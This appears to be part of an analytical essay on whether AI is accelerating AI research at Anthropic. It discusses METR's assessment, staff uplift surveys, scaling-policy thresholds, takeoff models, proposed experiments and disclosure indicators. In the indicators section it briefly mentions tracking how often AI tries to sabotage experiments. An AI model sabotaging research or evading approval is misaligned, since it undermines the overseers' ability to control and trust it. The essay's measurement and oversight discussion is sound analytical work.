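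Researchers can double their spending by having agents try twice as many ideas, but progress won't double if most of the extra ideas fail. This growth in spending also can't last long, because another year of doubling every five weeks would take the same researcher's spending to more than $8 million a day.

### Eight times the code

Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's claim that its typical engineer adds eight times as much finished code to the shared codebase per quarter as in 2021–2025. Anthropic says Claude writes more than 80% of this code. The company also tests how much each new model can speed up some training code. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had not released, made the code about 52 times as fast in April 2026. No outsider has audited these numbers, which Anthropic published days after filing to go public.

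Public tests also show rapid gains in the skills that research requires. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and was close to the maximum score fifteen months later. But reproducing a known result is easier than finding a new one, and a 52-fold gain on one piece of code does not imply an equal speedup in a whole company's research.

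Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, calculated how eight times as much code would affect research output. Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI speeds up nothing else. Under a Cobb-Douglas production function, research output is then proportional to the square root of code multiplied by the square root of everything else, so eight times the code multiplies output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

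When researchers produce eight times as much code, their total output roughly triples, whether code is a poor or a very good replacement for the rest of their work. If it's a poor replacement, researchers who code faster will spend less of their time coding and more on whatever now holds them up. AI would have to make coding about 23 times as fast for them to produce eight times as much code, and the time saved would raise their total output 2.75-fold. If code is a very good replacement, they will spend 95% of their time on it. AI then needs to make coding only 4.2 times as fast for the same eightfold increase, and total output rises 3.1-fold.

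The eightfold figure is also evidence against the strictest kind of bottleneck, in which research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. In that case, researchers who allocated their time sensibly would at most double their code, because even if they gave all their time to the other half of the job, they could only do twice as much of it.

All of this assumes that a line of code is as valuable as it was before AI, which is doubtful. AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, and allowing for this lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early 2025 trial, developers wrote around 1.8 times as much code per task when they could use AI, though the true figure could be between 1.2 and 2.6. If AI makes Anthropic's code longer by the same factor, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold and the uplift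 to about 2.

Some of the new code is also of little value. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to build things they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that maps all the tasks in a project. AI might speed up this kind of work more than twentyfold, but the result may be worth only 5–20% as much as ordinary code. Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, and notes that others at METR disagree.

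When researchers' output rises, AI progress speeds up by a smaller factor, because progress also depends on compute. Kwa uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research and development is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute unchanged, a 2.8-fold uplift makes progress about 1.8 times as fast. The eightfold increase in code therefore less than doubles the speed of progress, even before any correction for padded or useless code.

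### What the staff report

People can be wrong even about whether AI helps them at all, so asking researchers how much it helps is simple but unreliable. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly chose which tasks experienced open-source developers could do with AI. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. They were new to the tools and the models were much weaker, so the trial is no guide to AI's effect in late 2026, but it is still a good reason to distrust self-reports. METR could not easily repeat the trial later because developers had become too unwilling to work without AI.

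When Anthropic surveyed its staff in March 2026, the median respondent reported a fourfold increase in output. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked what the exact question was and how long people had spent answering it. METR (2026) criticised a separate survey in Anthropic's February risk report because the sample was small, the possible answers were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence.

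Cotra (2026) says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that by November, Anthropic staff were informally reporting a twelvefold uplift. The threefold rise since March may be more informative than either number, because any exaggeration by staff cancels out if it was by the same factor both times. But the March number came from a formal survey and the November one from informal reports, so the two may not be comparable.

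### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

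METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall judgement was that progress had been "around twice" as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

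Mowshowitz reports that an earlier Anthropic estimate was about 1.7. With public models alone, one could argue that Mythos Preview was a single step up and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. Including the unreleased internal models makes that much harder to argue. However, Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to those models.

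If the whole year brought two years' worth of progress, no single jump within it can have been worth more than about two years on this index, far less than the ten-year jumps that AI Impacts counted as discontinuities. dprkay finds that the scores fit a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, but even that jump would be small by historical standards.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and that other factors probably helped start it in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers told METR of "signs of life". Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

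Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that its findings depended on the removed material, and it acknowledged that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. The 80% is therefore an informed guess by people who saw the data.

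Bot Mutiny lists further reasons for caution. Partway through, Anthropic cancelled a planned check on how it divided its compute between improving its models and making them safe. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. Anthropic's benchmarks are also becoming too easy for its best models, which makes the newest scores the least reliable. Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that METR was also finding it harder to measure the abilities most relevant to AI research in public models.

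### A new training method as the cause

Anthropic may have sped up because it adopted a training method that OpenAI had used a year earlier. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024 and still active in November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the best scores on the ordinary Epoch index began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. That change came from OpenAI's release of the first *reasoning models*, which were trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI likewise found acceleration on three of four measures of AI ability and attributed it to reasoning models.

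Anthropic's scores did not speed up until late 2025, when they did so by about the same factor as OpenAI's had in 2024. If AI assistance had doubled the pace of a field that reasoning models had already made twice as fast, the best models should now be improving four times as fast as in early 2024. nostalgebraist instead sees one doubling at each company. Nobody attributed OpenAI's to help from AI, and nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's should have a different cause.

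METR's figures give this argument some support. When METR included models from every developer, the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Neither explanation rules out a company catching up. dprkay adds that two of the eleven Anthropic researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another researcher's favoured explanation was a "non-AI factor" that Anthropic redacted.

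But nostalgebraist's argument is mostly about why the pace changed in late 2025, and METR also thinks other factors mattered then. METR's 80% figure is about why progress was still so fast a year later. A one-time change in method could cause a lasting increase in speed only if the new method kept producing gains at the higher rate, as reinforcement learning may have done at OpenAI. Without the redacted evidence, outsiders can't tell which explanation is better. If the change in method explains most of the doubling, AI's contribution has been small and gives little reason to expect further acceleration.

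### Anthropic's "twice as fast" threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes the July 2026 version, Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than growth in compute or other inputs, is the cause.

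Anthropic's estimates had been approaching this level all year. In April it described the acceleration as "well short" of a sustained doubling due to AI. In August its public risk report put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

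In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic had already met it by then.

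Whether progress has sped up enough to meet the rule depends partly on how strictly one reads it. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from METR's estimates that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is less than the doubling due to AI that Anthropic discussed in April. The July rule requires only that the overall pace of progress has doubled and that AI could plausibly explain the doubling. METR's central estimates are close enough to an overall doubling that measurement error could determine whether the rule is met.

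### From twofold progress to tenfold labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have much more than doubled research labour. Cotra puts the increase at perhaps tenfold.

Overall progress comes from both training compute and software. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If compute still contributes one, doubling the total from two units to four requires three from software, so software must improve three times as fast. If software used to contribute two thirds of progress, it must improve 2.5 times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, partly because AI may not be responsible for the whole acceleration.

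Software progress depends on experiment compute as well as labour. Cotra assumes the two matter equally and neither imposes a ceiling. The speed of software progress is then proportional to the square root of labour, so doubling the speed takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. The table shows how the answer changes with these assumptions.

| Software's past share of progress | Software speed-up needed | Labour uplift, exponent 0.33 | Labour uplift, exponent 0.5 | Labour uplift, exponent 0.55 |
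|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2 times | 8 times | 4 times | 3.5 times |
| Two thirds | 2.5 times | 16 times | 6.3 times | 5.3 times |
| Half | 3 times | 27 times | 9 times | 7.4 times |

Kwa expected an uplift of about 3.5-fold to double progress, because Greenblatt's formula applies directly to overall progress and makes no separate allowance for training compute. Cotra's range of four- to ninefold assumes an exponent of 0.5 for labour. If labour mattered only half as much as experiment compute, giving it an exponent of 0.33, the required uplift could be 27-fold.

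Cotra's last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, and the human workforce was growing only fast enough to make up for this at the old pace. AI therefore has to supply more and more labour to keep progress at the new pace. For example, if the extra progress so far has made the next improvement 25% harder to find than it would otherwise have been, researchers need about 56% more labour, because 1.25 squared is about 1.56. An uplift of 6.3 then becomes about 10.

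A tenfold uplift in this sense is worth more than having ten times as many employees, because they would duplicate some of one another's work. Cotra compares it to researchers thinking, reading and talking ten times as fast, so that they live ten days for every day that passes outside.

Cotra notes that an estimate of ten is close to the twelvefold uplift that staff report. This is weak support, because such reports are unreliable and the table's range is wide. Kwa's estimate for the spring was only 2.5. It covered only coding, so both estimates could be right if AI has since begun to help a great deal with choosing and interpreting experiments. But a fourfold rise in about half a year would be very fast, and it is at least as likely that one of the estimates is far off.

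### Diminishing or compounding gains

If Cotra is right, ten times the labour has only doubled the pace of progress, as people who expect a limited speed-up would predict. Doubling it again would take more labour. If software used to contribute half of all progress, quadrupling the original pace requires software to improve seven times as fast, which takes 49 times the original labour even if ideas get no harder to find.

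The same numbers could also fit the start of a runaway acceleration, because the extra labour came from better models and better models are now arriving sooner. Suppose another year of progress multiplies the uplift by ten, to a hundredfold. Software would then improve ten times as fast as it used to, and AI as a whole about five and a half times as fast, again if ideas get no harder to find. That year's models would raise the uplift further. Cotra concludes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

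Lifland and colleagues, whose group wrote the *AI 2027* scenario of rapid takeoff, also moved their forecasts earlier. They calculated that AI was already speeding up progress as much as the scenario had predicted it would five months later. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This means roughly an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

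Both calculations leave out how quickly ideas get harder to find, which could decide the outcome. A company that makes five years' worth of progress in a year also uses up five years' worth of the easier ideas. A hundredfold uplift might then be only just enough to maintain the pace, or might fall short.

### Fifteen per cent and nine per cent

In September 2026, before METR's assessment, Cunningham and colleagues judged that AI's help was not yet growing fast enough to overcome this. For acceleration to sustain itself, they calculated, each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by 15% (about 1/6.5). They estimated the actual gain at 9%.

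To see where such a threshold comes from, suppose the index rises by 6.5 points whenever software becomes about 2.7 times as efficient, and that b, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, is 1. Once software is 2.7 times as efficient, research must also be 2.7 times as productive for software to keep improving by the same percentage each year. That requires research productivity to rise by about 15% per index point. If it rises by only 9% per point, research becomes about 1.8 times as productive over the same 6.5 points, and software's yearly percentage improvement falls by a third.

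The comparison is sensitive to both numbers. If b were 0.6, the threshold in this example would be about 9%, the same as the estimate, and the loop would already be on the edge of sustaining itself. The estimate is based on the uplift that engineers report, so it is too high if they overestimate how much AI helps them, or if a shortage of experiment compute keeps their extra output from speeding up progress by the same amount. But it is an average for the whole period since coding agents appeared, and the figure has been rising, so the latest value is probably higher.

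Later evidence has not clearly moved the estimate past the threshold. dprkay reads METR's graph as showing that Anthropic's index now rises by about 29 points a year. If staff uplift went from fourfold in March to twelvefold in early November, it tripled over about 18 points, or about 6% a point. If it instead went from Kwa's 2.5 in the spring to Cotra's ten, it quadrupled over about 14 points, or about 10% a point. Both rates are nearer to 9% than to 15%, but they are very rough, and Anthropic's index may not have quite the same scale as Epoch AI's. Faster progress does not by itself bring the loop closer to the threshold, because the index and the uplift are both rising more quickly.

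Anthropic's progress can still speed up below the threshold, because the company keeps adding staff and chips. Kwa estimates that compute triples each year, which by Greenblatt's formula multiplies research input by about 1.6 a year even if AI's help stops improving. If the 9% figure is right, Anthropic's faster pace depends partly on this growth.

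## Observations and experiments that would tell the views apart

Progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, which is compatible with a limited speed-up, the early part of a runaway acceleration, or a later jump. The table lists what people could expect to observe in each case, assuming nobody deliberately slows AI development.

| Observation | Sudden jump | Continuous runaway | Limited speed-up | Hard to tell apart |
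|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time between doublings of software efficiency | Fairly steady, then many doublings within days or weeks | Each shorter than the last, even with constant chips and staff | Short at first, then longer unless chips and staff keep growing | Runaway and limited, at first |
| Progress when compute growth slows | A jump can still happen on existing chips | Slows before full automation, but can keep speeding up after it | Slows | Runaway and limited, before full automation |
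| Acceleration before full automation | Little or none needed | Grows as AI takes over tasks | Grows, then levels off | Runaway and limited |
| Gap between successive models | One enormous step | Steps keep getting larger | Steps get larger for a while | Jump and runaway, for outsiders |
| Gap between leading companies | One company leaves the rest behind | The same lead in months is worth more and more | The same lead in months is worth less and less | Jump and runaway, near the end |
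| Economic effects before the strongest systems | Small | Small if the runaway is quick | Large, spread over years | Jump and a quick runaway |

### Doubling times and chip purchases

A short doubling time is weak evidence of a runaway, because a limited speed-up can also begin with very short doublings. In the earlier example, where automation immediately raised research effort 32-fold, the first three doublings of efficiency took 11, 23 and 46 days. In a runaway, each doubling would be shorter than the one before, with chips and human staff held constant. Observers would need to see two or three doublings in a row after full automation to tell which was happening.

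Companies keep buying chips, so a year in which they had to stop would be very informative. If compute had been tripling each year, Greenblatt's formula implies that AI would have to multiply research labour by an extra factor of 2.5 each year to make up for the lost growth. If AI already did nearly all the research and progress still slowed sharply, a limited speed-up would look much more likely. A slowdown before then would be weak evidence, since progress would slow at that stage even if a runaway were going to begin later.

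Acceleration before full automation doesn't distinguish a runaway from a limited speed-up, because AI takes over tasks gradually in both. It is mild evidence against a runaway that comes without warning.

### Models, companies and revenue

Customers see only the released models, so they could mistake a runaway for a jump. The company could check by testing the versions of a model it saved during training and the smaller trial models that came before it. A real jump would appear as a huge difference between two neighbouring versions, or between a new method and the best cruder form of that method.

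The gap between companies is easier for outsiders to observe. Suppose one company stays three months ahead of another. In the earlier example with an r of 1.4, its advantage in software efficiency grew to about 35-fold within 18 months of full automation. With an r of 0.7, the advantage would shrink from 1.6-fold to 1.3-fold over the same period. A widening gap would therefore be evidence against a limited speed-up, unless the leader was also buying chips faster or hiding its methods better.

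Economic effects can't distinguish a foom from a year-long runaway, because either could be over before most firms had changed how they work. Christiano's output-doubling test would classify both as fast. AI companies' revenue responds sooner than world output does. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026.

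Even this may not be a real acceleration. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so their combined revenue grows faster as Anthropic's share of it rises. Suppose one company has 90% of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while the other has 10% and grows tenfold. The total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although each company's growth rate stays the same.

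### Why the existing evidence is hard to read

Labour and compute have usually grown together, so it is hard to tell which caused the progress. METR ruled out training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but experiment compute may have contributed. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Allowing for this extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%, compared with METR's guess of about 80%.

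Greenblatt's formula explains why the difference is so large. If software progress became 2.5 times as fast with no extra experiment compute, research labour must have risen 5.3-fold. If labour and compute rose by the same factor, each would need to rise only 2.5-fold, and labour would account for only 55% of the gain. Applying that 55% to METR's 80% gives 44%. But this assumes that Anthropic responded fully to the incentive, and outsiders would need a history of its experiment compute to check.

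Benchmarks also favour tasks with clear answers. METR's estimate that progress had doubled in speed applies to well-defined tasks, and Lorica notes that it's unclear how far the estimate extends to more complex work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that tests of AI research ability mostly cover software engineering and leave out choosing which ideas to pursue. A rapid acceleration in narrow skills could therefore be mistaken for a general one. Test questions can also leak into training data.

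Secrecy makes both problems worse. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on what share of their research budgets companies spend running AI for their own researchers. METR saw more, but Anthropic's redactions prevent other researchers from testing METR's explanation against a different one.

Better data would still not rule out a threshold that AI has yet to reach. If AI had gone fourteen years without a jump, and the chance of a jump were the same every year, that chance could still be as high as 19% a year at the usual 95% confidence level. The chance might also change once automated researchers began trying far more ideas than people ever had. AI Impacts' survey of other technologies suggests a much lower figure, but it can't show whether intelligence has a threshold of its own.

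### What would count against foom or a gradual takeoff

The foom view would be much less plausible if AI did nearly all AI research, including the theoretical work, for a year or more and internal tests showed no single jump equal to more than a year or two of earlier progress. Yudkowsky expected the jump at about the point where AI could do such work, so people who still expected one would have to explain why the threshold was higher.

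The best current reason to expect a hidden breakthrough is that people learn from far less text than language models do. If models caught up through many modest improvements, that reason could disappear, and a single discovery would have less left to achieve. Foom would also become less likely if rivals matched each major discovery within weeks, even if the discoveries were large.

The prediction of a gradual takeoff would be hard to defend if efficiency doubled several times in a row, each time faster than the last, while the company's chips and staff stayed constant. It would also be hard to defend if automation suddenly made progress ten times as fast, even if the pace then slowly fell, because several years' worth of progress could still arrive within months. Rapid gains on open-ended work would be stronger evidence against a gradual takeoff than equally rapid gains in mathematics, because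 slow progress on open-ended work is one of the main reasons to expect society to have time to adapt.

### Giving teams different amounts of labour and compute

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers to see how much the budget affects the improvements they find. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying labour as well. This would be expensive with people, so it would be cheaper to vary the number of automated researchers on each team.

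Such a trial would estimate ρ, the parameter for how easily labour can replace compute. Each team could try to reduce the compute needed to train a model to a fixed score, without seeing the other teams' results. Some teams would have a hundred times as much AI labour as others but the same number of chips. With the equal weights used earlier, a fourfold gain from the extra labour would imply a ρ of about −0.4 and favour a limited speed-up. A gain of tenfold or more would imply a ρ of 0 or above, which would make a runaway easier to sustain. The trial would provide little evidence about a foom, because an average over ordinary projects can easily miss one rare discovery.

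The trial has to compare very different amounts of research labour. If a company only doubled its labour, output would rise by 38% with a ρ of −0.4 and by 41% with a ρ of 0. No realistic trial could detect that difference, although only the first value implies a ceiling on output.

The easiest proposal to carry out from Cunningham and colleagues is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. If managers expected 10% more progress from doubling either input but 70% more from doubling both, the inputs would be near-perfect complements, and extra AI researchers would achieve little without more chips. If they expected 30% from either and 70% from both, the inputs would behave roughly as in the Cobb-Douglas formula. But the second set of answers would also fit a fairly low ceiling on how much extra researchers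 could speed up progress without more compute, because managers would be describing small changes from the mix they know.

The question about doubling both inputs would help to estimate l, which describes how much extra effort speeds up progress. An answer of 70% implies an l of about 0.77. However, managers' guesses may be poor. When METR criticised Anthropic's earlier staff survey, it noted that it had struggled to get well-calibrated answers to similar questions in its own research. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed both the trial and the survey among the missing evidence.

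### Comparing an older model with a newer one

A different trial could measure how much research productivity rises as models improve. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a rise of about 9% per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, below their 15% threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so a company could randomly assign the two models to different teams and compare the teams' results.

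A difference of a few percentage points would probably get lost in the ordinary variation between teams, so it would be easier to compare models five points apart. The better model would about double research productivity at 15% a point, and raise it by about 54% at 9% a point. A doubling would favour a runaway, while a result near 54% would favour a limited speed-up for now. But the gain per point may be rising, so a company would have to repeat the trial with each new generation of models.

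METR's 2025 trial with open-source developers was similar, but it compared working with AI to working without it. Its participants also worked on ordinary software, so it could not measure the value of a slightly better model in AI research.

### Testing improvements at several scales

Researchers have already begun testing whether software can keep improving without larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues found, according to a summary by Cunningham and colleagues, that the efficiency of initial training improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest scale. If research effort grew threefold a year, the first rate implies an r of about 0.37 and the second about 0.83. Both values are below 1, but they exclude improvements made after initial training.

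Josephson and colleagues at the University of Chicago found in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that the algorithmic improvements that help large models most also take the most compute to find and validate. This favours a limited speed-up, because a company with a fixed stock of chips would have trouble finding the improvements it most needed.

Much could depend on scale. In an extreme case, a better algorithm would help only as far as the company had enough training compute to use it. Automated researchers might then produce years' worth of better algorithms in a month, but the models would barely improve until more chips arrived.

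In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues raise a possible explanation that is more favourable to a runaway. Companies have bought more chips every year, so they have had good reason to look for methods that work well on large clusters and little reason to look for ones that don't need them. A company could test this by having AI researchers improve models for several months using a small, fixed amount of compute, then trying their best methods at larger sizes. Rapid gains at every size would favour a runaway. If the gains disappeared in large models, or existed only there, the bottleneck would look more serious. A method that did almost nothing below a certain size but brought an enormous gain above it would support the case for a jump.

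Ho and Whitfill also want to know how much software progress comes from better data. Researchers could train four models with the same compute, one for each pairing of an old or new algorithm with old or new data. If most of the gain came from the new data, Ho and Whitfill would consider a software intelligence explosion less likely, because the supply of good data might not grow as quickly as the supply of AI researchers. But that conclusion would depend on the kind of data. Filtering web text better may help only once, whereas Cunningham and colleagues think AI could help produce new practice problems.

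All these experiments have a practical limit, because testing whether an improvement works at the scale of the best models requires a training run of that size, which few organisations can afford. A commenter on a repost of Ho and Whitfill's essay doubted that such experiments were the right approach, and suggested studying what stops AI from automating real research tasks, such as its difficulty in learning continuously. That would help predict when full automation arrives, but would not measure what happens afterwards. Ho and Whitfill mention another cheap source of evidence: whether past improvements came mostly from the companies with the most compute or repeatedly from the same few researchers.

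### Fourteen indicators and a research budget

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes fourteen indicators that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. About half mainly concern human oversight, such as how often AI tries to sabotage experiments and which actions it may take without approval. The others include:

- AI's scores on research tasks, alone and in comparison with people and mixed teams
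- the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance
- how researchers spend their time, recorded automatically, and how much they think AI helps
- the number of researchers and the spread in their performance
- the division of compute between activities
- the share of research spending that goes to compute

The fall in required compute is most directly relevant to the dispute because efficiency progress was the largest uncertainty in Tadepalli's simulations. Chan, Padarath and colleagues want companies to report efficiency improvements in both training and running models. They consider this moderately to highly feasible, depending on whether a company has to train new models for the comparison.

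Some other indicators are ambiguous. A rising share of spending on compute could mean that AI is replacing researchers, but it could also mean that researchers are short of compute and their employer is buying more. Reporting the compute used for experiments separately from the compute used to run AI researchers would help show which. Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for sensitive figures like these, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals.

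Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for a more detailed research budget, with separate figures over time for human researchers, experiment compute and the compute used to run AI researchers. They also ask for the training compute of recent models. Outsiders could use the budget to calculate how fast total research effort is growing, then compare that with software progress to estimate r.

Suppose a company's human research staff doubles in a year, its experiment compute triples and its AI labour grows tenfold, while its software becomes three times as efficient. If it spends 35% of its budget on staff, 60% on experiments and 5% on AI labour, effort grows about 2.8-fold and r is about 1.08. If the shares are 25%, 45% and 30%, effort grows 3.9-fold and r is 0.81. The same progress could therefore fit a runaway (r above 1) or a limited speed-up (r below 1), depending on how the company divides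 its budget, which it keeps secret.

This calculation assumes that software has been improving at a steady percentage rate, so it would be misleading during an acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues list a better method for that case among their future work.

The budget could also provide a rough check on the 15% threshold. If companies spend efficiently, a 1% increase in an input that takes up 20% of the research budget raises research output by about 0.2%. Older studies imply that one more point on the Epoch index is worth about 15–30% more AI labour. For each point to raise research productivity by 15%, AI labour would then have to make up between half and all of the research budget. These studies are out of date and used different tasks, so the answer could easily change, but the share of spending on AI labour would still be one of the most useful numbers a company could publish.

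### What companies now disclose

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. Anthropic also plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would monitor these measurements and report incidents.

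OpenAI has published figures on its researchers' productivity, the speed of experiments and the use of coding agents for different research tasks. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), OpenAI also reports how often agents succeed at tasks of different lengths and how often people have to intervene. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said what values of these measurements would lead it to limit automation, although Anthropic has a separate threshold for the overall pace of progress.

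Both companies publish these figures voluntarily and choose what to measure, so the figures are hard to compare. Chan, Winter and colleagues say that existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover a company's use of AI in its own research or don't specify which indicators to report. They want governments to consider requiring standard reports to regulators and outside auditors. These would cover the split in research spending, the share of research contributions that AI produces and the pace of efficiency improvements.
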